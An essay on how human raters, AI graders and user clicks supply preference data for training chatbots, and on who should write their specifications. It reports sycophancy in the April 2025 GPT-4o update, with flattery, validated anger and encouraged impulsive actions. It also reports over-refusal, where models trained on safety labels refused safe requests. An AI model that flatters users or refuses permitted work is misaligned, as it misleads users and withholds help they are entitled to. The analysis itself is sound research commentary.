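A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also reflect careful judgment. Suppose two people rate five prompts about child safety, ranging from a question about car seats to a request for help with grooming. Random groups of five scores from either person have a variance of about 900. The first person rates the child safety prompts 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, with a variance of 14 and a ratio of 0.02. The second rates them 20, 50, 70, 90 and 100, with a variance of 824 and a ratio of 0.92. The second person has rated these prompts more sensibly, even though their ratio is near 1.

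The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters are more permissive about harm. Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, since raters who score everything in a theme near 100 have little room to vary.

To see how this affects majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled it harmful if most scored it above 50. They report, as noted earlier, that 18.6% of labels flipped without the inconsistent raters. But in the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. That makes 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. If so, removing inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the labels.

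Even 11% is a substantial change, but it came from removing half the raters, and the prompts were mostly borderline ones where the majority could easily flip. It is also unclear which set of labels was better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model. OpenAI's summarization researchers had found no improvement when they left out raters with low agreement rates.

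### Neither a good vote nor a good reading

Both views have a problem if many labels come from people without a stable opinion. Elections count the ballots of people who would vote differently tomorrow, so someone who treats raters as voters can't discard a label just because it is unstable. But the point of combining votes fairly is to reflect what people want, and a score that depends on a prompt's wording doesn't do that.

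On the instrument view, random changes of mind matter less than effects that most raters share, because shared effects don't cancel out over many labels. The first reactor prompt scored about 80 on average and the second scored 65, even though about 90 people had rated both.

In response to the suggestion that better statistical models could handle these problems, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that one model of noise shouldn't treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences alike, because a constructed preference contains some information about values and a non-attitude contains none. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company can't avoid it by hiring people with particular traits.

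The findings apply less clearly to raters with detailed guidelines, because both datasets asked people for their own views. Someone with no opinion about boron levels in a reactor can still check whether a prompt asks for help disabling a safety system. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement between people, but didn't test whether each person would give the same label twice.

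### Asking the same people in different ways

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested how much labels depend on the form of the question. They recruited 33 graduate students to label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. Two students labeled each comparison in two formats at different times. In one format, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one, or neither. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions generic and didn't define "quality".

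The students' choices matched their own earlier preferences only 60% of the time. In most mismatches, a student had a preference in one format and none in the other, but in about 12% of cases students reversed their preference. By this simple measure, students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as two different students agreed with each other when they saw both answers together (59%).

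The comparisons that caused the most disagreement also differed between the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If certain answers exposed deep differences in values, the same ones should have been contentious in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on how researchers ask than on the answers. But only two people judged each comparison, so a single careless label could make an easy case look contentious, and the overlap may understate how much the answers matter.

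People seem to be more stable about what they want in general. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after about two years and showed them their original descriptions of how AI should behave. About 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, though it is easy to agree with a reasonable statement you wrote yourself.

The same people then talked with four models and both scored and ranked them. The model they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. Someone may therefore know that they want honest and concise answers but be unsure which of four conversations was best. This suggests that a company could learn more about people's values by asking them about general rules than by inferring those values from thousands of comparisons.

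Kirk and colleagues also found that each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. Longer answers may contain more useful information, but a company that wants concise ones would have to say so in its guidelines.

### Do raters' backgrounds matter under strict guidelines?

If guidelines leave room for raters' values, people from different groups may rate differently. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits, whereas features of the prompts explained 27%.

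Other studies differ on how much demographics matter. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, people chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, and their preferences were similar across all recorded groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used each group's majority labels to infer the rules its members applied. One rule, about manipulative misinformation, fitted college-educated raters but not those with less education, though the paper doesn't claim that education caused the difference.

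None of this shows whether such differences persist under strict guidelines. The closest evidence compares ordinary raters with experts. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) examined images that every expert had judged safe. White men from Generation Z mostly agreed with the experts, but South Asian women from Generation X rated many of the images as more harmful. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a similar dataset in which the experts followed prescribed guidelines. The ordinary raters might have differed less if they had followed the same guidelines, or the guidelines might have missed harms that some raters recognized.

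Guidelines can also require raters to draw on their own background. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, raters had to consult written standards in borderline cases. They also had to judge whether an answer encouraged harm "within the legal and social context" of a particular place. Raters in India and Taiwan could therefore give different labels and both be applying the standards correctly.

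A better test would be to recruit raters from several groups, give detailed guidelines to a random half of them, and see whether the differences between groups shrink. Companies could run it cheaply, but Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the developers of major models have disclosed almost nothing about their raters' backgrounds or training since 2022.

### How far can better guidelines go?

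A developer can reply that an open case is a reason to improve the guidelines. It can do this in three main ways, all of which would help with the tired user. It can ask raters separately whether each answer is accurate, refers the user to an expert and causes needless anxiety. It can add examples showing which warnings are needless. It can also revise the text to say that raters should accept some anxiety for the sake of accuracy when a serious illness is possible.

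If the company splits the question into narrower ones, it makes the trade-off instead of the rater. Buyl and colleagues agree that judging whether an answer helps with illegal activity takes less discretion than judging which of two answers is "safer". DeepMind split the question into rules for Sparrow, although raters still disagreed about some of them. Examples work better than splitting when raters interpret a word differently, provided the company knows that they do. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria.

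They also suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items without warning. In their example, this adds $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000. The repeated items would catch careless raters and unstable opinions, but not a rater who consistently misreads a rule. Companies could replace raters with AI graders, but somebody would still have to decide what the guidelines mean.

Revision gets harder as the guidelines grow. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases where no principle favors an answer, but probably creates more conflicts. Making principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. With 21 principles, 210 pairs might conflict, and the right trade-off for each pair may depend on the case. A company can start with the conflicts that raters meet most often, but each new rule is another one that raters have to remember and may misread.

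In the remaining cases, the company can let raters report that the guidelines don't settle the comparison. The company can then write a rule or leave the comparison out of training. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the results. Without such an option, a rater who has no idea which answer the company would prefer gives the same kind of label as one who is certain.

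## What does replacing raters with AI graders or users show?

A company that can't get its raters to apply its rules consistently can give the rules to a language model instead. Anthropic did so in 2022 for judgments about harm, and OpenAI described a similar approach to refusals in 2024. This is the replacement test in practice, and it is good evidence that the companies thought their raters' job was to apply rules. Companies also collect judgments from ordinary users, who have no guidelines. Users' clicks look more like votes, but OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 even though many people liked it.

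### From a principle to a preference label

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harm without human labels about harm. They wrote a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers had the model criticize its own answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. They repeated this several times and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

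The second stage produced the preference labels:

1. The model from the first stage wrote two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. The researchers drew one of the 16 principles at random. One of them favored what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. Another model, the AI grader, received the conversation, the principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question.
4. The researchers recorded the probability that the grader gave to each answer, such as 80% for A and 20% for B.
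5. They mixed these labels with human labels about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued with reinforcement learning as usual.

In all, 182,831 comparisons came from the AI grader and 135,296 from people.

The researchers still had to decide how far to trust the grader. Its probabilities worked much better as labels than a simple choice of A or B. But when the grader wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% every time, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 60% corresponds to a score difference of 0.4, compared with 4.6 for 99%.

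Drawing one principle at random for each comparison is a random dictatorship with principles in place of voters. Each of the 16 principles determines about a sixteenth of the labels, so a concern that appears in several principles has more influence. If five principles were about rudeness and one was about illegal advice, rudeness would determine five times as many labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that many of their principles were quite similar. They chose the principles ad hoc for research and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

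Anthropic used a model partly for speed, since it wouldn't have to collect new labels whenever it changed its aims. Another reason was transparency, because people can read 16 principles but can't work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

Crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive answers, and the resulting chatbot often refused to discuss anything controversial. For the new project's tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older models' harmlessness scores then moved closer together, probably because of the new instructions. The researchers evidently saw the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers as a problem to correct, which fits the instrument view.

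### Scoring answers against small propositions

OpenAI's version gave the grader much less freedom. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves a model to decide what counts as harmful. They broke OpenAI's example policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. Rules then specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable.

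The grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a formula adds the results to an ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{total} = R_{helpful} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *R*_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, φ_i is the probability that proposition *i* is true, and *w*_i is its weight. Suppose a user asks for malware and the grader is certain about every proposition. With made-up weights, the scores could be:

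| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+1.5) | Criticizes the user (−1.2) | Complies (−3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the malware | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Refuses with a lecture | 0.6 | +1.5 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refuses briefly | 0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

To find the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality and had a computer adjust the weights so that, as far as possible, every better answer scored at least a point higher than every worse one. Because the rules determined the ranking, there were no conflicting opinions about safety to combine. People supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and the researchers labeled 518 answers themselves to refine the grader's instructions.

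Mu and colleagues also trained a model on safety labels from human raters who had done similar work for several months. In one experiment, when messages were about self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would be no use to people elsewhere. Correcting such labels often means relabeling old data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. With AI graders, researchers can rewrite the instructions and apply them to all the data immediately.

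A second, worse problem was that the first model trained on the raters' safety labels refused every safe request in the test. The researchers had asked raters to collect diverse answers to each prompt but hadn't said how many answers to safe requests should be needless refusals. Only a third of the safe requests had such an example, too few for the reward model to learn that refusing was wrong. The researchers fixed the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50.

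These failures had more to do with incomplete instructions than with raters misreading them. Mu and colleagues say that when instructions are underspecified, raters may have to fall back on "personal biases". Someone who sees raters as voters might describe at least some of those biases as values.

Even with the repaired data, the model trained on human safety labels refused 15% of safe requests, though it never gave an unsafe answer in the researchers' own evaluation. The model trained with rules refused 3% of safe requests and gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unsafe answer is compared with a needless refusal. The evaluators were team members who knew the policy very well, so the result shows which model came closer to OpenAI's policy, but not which one the public would have preferred.

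### Training on the specification itself

OpenAI has since tried to train its models more directly on its specification. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned to use its new public specification as guidelines for the researchers and "AI trainers" who work on RLHF, and to explore how far models could learn directly from the text. In the *Model Spec* (2025), the company said it was training its models to align to the document's principles.

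One technique that involves no rater is deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the relevant policies and is trained to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls such techniques helpful but incomplete, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI treats behavior that training has accidentally made inconsistent with the Model Spec as "a serious bug", as a company would treat a fault in an instrument, and may fix either the model or the document.

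Specialists can also put their knowledge into a scoring rubric. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might award five points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct three for ruling out a heart attack without an examination. An AI grader could then apply the rubric to thousands of answers. In Coyne's terms, the doctor supplies evidence about medicine, but once per question instead of once per pair of answers. A doctor who writes a rubric may influence a model far more than an ordinary rater, but the company can still change the points.

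More recently, OpenAI has moved towards broader principles. Its October 2026 update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes the Model Spec around five values so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, and OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles.

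Mu and colleagues did nearly the reverse when they split a policy into narrow questions to limit the grader's discretion. The new Model Spec relies on a model's discretion in more cases. OpenAI had argued in March 2026 that a model can't work out which trade-offs to make between values from intelligence alone. A more capable model may therefore understand the five values better without weighing them as OpenAI would.

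### Were the raters ever voters?

Replacing raters with a model makes sense if their job was to apply the company's rules, but much less sense if the company needed their consent, which a model can't give for them. Anthropic and OpenAI judged the replacement by how the resulting chatbots behaved, and neither company's paper describes the raters' loss of influence as bad for them. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't regard raters as constituents, at least on questions of harm.

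The evidence is weaker for other questions, since both companies kept human labels for helpfulness. Perhaps they thought people's own wishes should count there. A more practical explanation is that helpfulness is harder to reduce to rules, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge for writing a good essay. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues say they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harm, but left out the human labels for harm to show that the technique worked.

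Like the other tests, even replacing raters completely would show only how companies treat raters, not how companies should treat them. Someone who thinks raters are entitled to a vote can accept everything in the two papers and conclude that the companies took that vote away.

AI graders also pose a problem for the instrument view. Coyne argues that designers extend their own judgment when they choose a constitution's principles, but the model that applies those principles draws on its training text. Its idea of what a polite person would say may reflect community standards, some moral reasoning of its own, or a mixture. A company that replaces its raters to get its own standard applied may therefore get someone else's, and the people who wrote the training text never agreed to decide how a chatbot should behave.

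### How often do AI graders agree?

If a written specification settled most cases, different models applying it should usually reach the same verdict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's full Model Spec to three AI graders, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The graders judged whether answers from OpenAI's models were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two graders agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Together, these figures imply that the graders would have agreed nearly half the time by chance.

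That is close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters, though the tasks differed. The graders had access to the whole specification, so forgotten rules are unlikely to explain their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles.

The scenarios were unusually hard because the researchers had generated them to force a choice between two values. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A grader could fail an answer for ignoring the user's instructions or for promising savings that nobody can guarantee. Agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

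When three graders disagree, the company again needs an aggregation rule. Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five OpenAI models they tested broke the specification, since these might reveal a fault in the specification itself. Among the scenarios on which the models' answers differed most, they found such failures in 9.7% of cases when a majority of graders had to object to an answer, and in 49.4% when one objection was enough. The voting rule changed the result about fivefold, even though no human preferences were being combined.

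Narrower questions help AI graders, as detailed guidelines helped people in the hate speech experiment. In OpenAI's project on refusals, the largest grader matched the researchers' labels on 93.6% of propositions, and the smallest on 44%. The researchers had refined the grader's instructions on the same examples, so the 93.6% may be slightly too high. But it measures agreement with the people applying the policy, which matters more than agreement between graders on the instrument view.

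*SpecEval* (2025) also used narrower questions, giving graders one statement from a specification at a time, along with good and bad examples. When each model graded its own answers, it found a gap of nearly 20% between developers in how reliably their models met their own published specifications. Averaging the verdicts of graders from three companies gave similar scores, but graders can have similar averages and still disagree about many individual answers. If two graders each pass 80% of answers but fail completely different ones, they agree only 60% of the time.

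A company that uses a single grader won't see these disagreements. When human raters misread a principle in different ways, their errors partly cancel out. If a single model misreads it, the same mistake can affect every label that depends on that principle, which would be about 11,000 of Anthropic's 182,831. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to models could magnify the models' biases, and they recommend checking the rules carefully and possibly combining them with human data.

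### When users do the judging

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, compare two models' answers and pick one or declare a tie. Lambert explains that some companies train on choices like these, while others use them only to compare models.

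These users have no guidelines to follow, so if one likes a chatty answer and another finds it irritating, neither has made a mistake. In that respect, their labels are closer to votes than those of paid raters working under instructions.

But users also judge replies to their own questions, so training on their judgments can reward models for telling them what they want to hear. Someone who is angry at their boss may not reward a reply that suggests the boss has a point. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce flattery, but a stranger may not know what the user needed.

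### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they fit the Model Spec and whether users like them. The company decides how much each one counts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

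A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on the user signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 1. If the user signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.52. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.70, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

OpenAI blames the clicks only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change.

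Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers, whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec". Some of them said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

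OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, but later said that "this was the wrong call". The testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the company's measurements, and the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior even if user trials looked good.

OpenAI could overrule its users, so by that test they had no authority. It said that user feedback was critical, but that the company was responsible for interpreting it correctly. People would not accept that claim from an election official talking about ballots. OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came even closer to the instrument view. It said the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach models how to apply the Model Spec's principles. Most people who click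 have probably never read the Model Spec.

User feedback after the launch was among the signals that convinced OpenAI something was wrong, so the withdrawal wasn't simply a case of experts overruling the public. Some people may have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

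### Are the people who click an electorate?

Thumbs-up data can misrepresent even the people who use a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same flattering answer, and 600 like it while 400 don't. If 5% of those who like it click thumbs-up and 2% of the others click thumbs-down, the company gets 30 positive clicks and 8 negative ones. The clicks show 79% approval, although only 60% of the users liked the answer. Clicks also don't amount to one vote per person, because someone who uses ChatGPT all day can click far more often than someone who opens it once a month.

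People who never use the chatbot can't rate its answers, even if those answers affect them. For example, a user may click thumbs-up when a flattering model encourages them to send a furious message to their sister, but the sister can't rate that advice.

Users are also told little about what they are deciding. A thumbs-up means roughly that the user liked an answer, not that they want ChatGPT to talk that way to all its users, who numbered about 500 million a week in 2025. Users don't know how much weight OpenAI gives their clicks, and OpenAI hadn't agreed beforehand to accept the result. On Coyne's account, these users lacked authority because it requires both a representative group and the designers' consent.

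Arena's visitors have a better idea of what they are doing, because the site exists to compare models. But they choose whether to take part and what to ask, so a model could do well there by pleasing people who enjoy testing chatbots. They also may not know whether a developer will later train on their choices.

A supporter of the voter view could reply that this shows only that clicks are a poor way to collect votes. OpenAI could instead draw a random sample of the public, explain what was at stake, and ask whether ChatGPT should flatter people. Someone who had enjoyed being flattered might still vote no. Participants in the PRISM-X study had fairly stable views on how AI should behave in general, though their ratings of particular conversations were less consistent.

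After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that a single default couldn't capture every preference. It planned to let users choose among several personalities and was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior. Letting people choose a personality would settle many disagreements about tone without a vote, but not whether ChatGPT should encourage an angry user to act on their anger, because that also affects the person they are angry with.

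## Who should write the specification, and does voting belong there?

If raters and AI graders only apply rules that are the same for everybody, the values that count are those of the people who write the rules. Someone who sees raters as instruments for applying a specification can therefore still want the public to vote on that specification. Voters would at least see what they were deciding, whereas a rater comparing two answers can't know what the reward model will learn from the choice.

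The opposing argument is that rules leave too many decisions open. Suppose the public votes for a rule that chatbots should treat political questions even-handedly. Somebody still has to decide whether an answer may call a party's tax plan "unfunded". If the company decides all such cases, the public has settled only the general rule, which hardly anyone disputed. Coyne argues that some labeling tasks, mainly those about political controversy, should themselves carry public authority.

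Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with public input. Anthropic's project asked people about rules, and OpenAI's asked them about answers.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, to train a chatbot on principles from the American public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults representative of the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it.

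Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. This was a reasonable judgment about feasibility, but it also kept a controversial question out of the vote.

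To combine the votes, the researchers used a formula that protects minorities. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, with nearly twice as many people in the larger group. Each statement then received a *group-aware consensus* score:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group B})$$

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 79% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.48. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, so only the second statement would have qualified.

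*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. People who disagree with a principle still get a chatbot that follows it, but the formula requires much more than a majority. The formula also violates something like Arrow's independence axiom. The software forms the groups from votes on all the statements, so if people voted differently on free speech, some could move between groups, and that could change whether a statement about disability passes.

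The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, partly to make the two documents comparable. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior to encourage than bad behavior to avoid. The models did about equally well on math and language tests, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether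 the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

More surprisingly, the public's model matched Americans' answers to opinion surveys slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points in every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with its principles about impartiality. So a vote on rules can produce a chatbot that shares fewer of the voters' opinions, if the voters want it to be impartial. Training on the same people's favorite answers to political questions might have produced one that shares more of them.

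The researchers had the final say throughout. They acknowledge that their decisions about merging, rewording and cut-offs could have made the constitution less faithful to the public's views, and they released the data so that others could check. The process did not oblige Anthropic to use the result in its products.

The participants also voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left trade-offs between principles to the model. This mattered because the principles often conflicted when Buyl and colleagues applied them to real comparisons.

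### OpenAI's study of its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants needed to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts according to their own preferences, and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose prompts whose best answer was a matter of opinion, and generated three of the four answers to represent different views.

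OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show that participants approved of the Model Spec, because OpenAI didn't ask them to read it. OpenAI also warns that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. If it interpreted vague passages the way most people would like, the agreement rate would overstate how well the text itself matches people's preferences.

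Two methods turned the rankings into amendments, and neither was a voting rule. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

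OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy, products already in development, and risks that a survey of individual preferences couldn't reveal. They adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants wanted the model to produce tailored political content and erotica, and OpenAI adopted neither change. OpenAI's post mentions the danger of targeted political persuasion on a large scale, which someone ranking four answers to one prompt might not consider.

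The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October includes two relevant examples. In one, the model should agree to write a paragraph criticizing conversion therapy. In the other, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and the model should offer support instead of directing them to a hardware store. Both match concerns from the study, but neither mentions it, so the connection is likely rather than certain. The same version still prohibited erotica in most contexts, although OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow it where age-appropriate.

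OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood them. By the test of overruling, they supplied evidence of public opinion but had no authority over the result. Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably mixes authority with evidence. Its participants came closer to being voters, because a formula turned their votes into rules without the company reviewing each result. But Anthropic had not agreed beforehand to be bound by those rules.

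### When votes on rules contradict votes on cases

Voting on rules avoids one mismatch between elections and RLHF, because voters can choose from a fixed list of statements instead of unlimited possible answers. It also brings back axioms that a company could drop for its raters, such as anonymity, which requires that all voters count equally. It would be hard to justify giving one citizen extra weight in a vote on what a chatbot may say about abortion.

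Rules also have consequences in combination, which can cause a problem called the *discursive dilemma*. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analyzed it in 2002. Suppose three people vote on two rules for a chatbot:

- Rule 1: Give adults frank advice about drinking alcohol.
- Rule 2: Treat users as adults unless there is evidence that they aren't.

Each voter thinks the chatbot should give this advice to a user of unknown age if both rules are right, and otherwise shouldn't.

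| Voter | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Advise a user of unknown age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent. Both rules pass by two votes to one, and together they require the chatbot to give the advice. But if the same people vote directly on whether the chatbot should give the advice, they vote against it by two to one.

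If a project like Collective Constitutional AI asked these three people about the rules, it would build a chatbot that gives the advice. If a project like OpenAI's showed them two answers, it would find that most prefer the one without the advice. OpenAI would then have to work out which rule to change, even though a majority supports each rule. The company acknowledges that deciding whether opinions about single conversations justify a general change is "not an exact science".

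List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a ballot includes two independent statements and a third that is true exactly when both of the others are. They showed that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of ballots from consistent voters
- treat all voters equally
- decide every statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement
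- always reach a complete and consistent set of verdicts

A developer could reasonably give up the third condition, which resembles Arrow's independence axiom. The developer could then let people vote on the rules and deduce the answer to each case from the results. This suits a specification, which has to cover many cases that nobody has voted on, but it rewards strategic voting. Voter 2 agrees with Rule 1 but doesn't want the chatbot to advise users of unknown age. This voter can get the preferred result by voting against Rule 1 anyway, which defeats it by two votes to one.

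A higher threshold makes the dilemma less likely. If two rules each have 85% support, at least 70% of voters accept both, so a majority also accepts what follows from them. Collective Constitutional AI's cut-off required about 85% support for a statement that was equally popular in both groups. But if a case depends on four rules with 85% support each, as few as 40% of voters may accept all four.

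A company could reduce the risk further by asking participants about both the rules and their consequences. If the answers conflict, it could show them the conflict and let them vote again. Voter 2 might then decide that frank advice about alcohol is harmless enough for everyone, or voter 1 might become more worried about children.

### Who wrote the current specifications?

Neither company leaves its specification to a public vote. OpenAI said in March 2026 that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec and that dozens of people have contributed text. A broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The public can influence the document through feedback forms, published criticism and projects such as the collective alignment study. OpenAI says public feedback led to many of the changes since 2024, but it doesn't promise to accept any particular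 result.

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec keeps this division of power. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the document is still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which neither developers nor users can override.

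Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Its acknowledgments thank colleagues at Anthropic and external reviewers but mention no public vote or survey. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company also consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. These experts could improve the document without making it more representative of Claude's users.

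Anthropic has also invited outsiders to criticize the constitution. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues responded in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* by urging the company to base the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would limit Anthropic's discretion without a vote, and could protect minorities from a hostile majority if the company did hold a vote.

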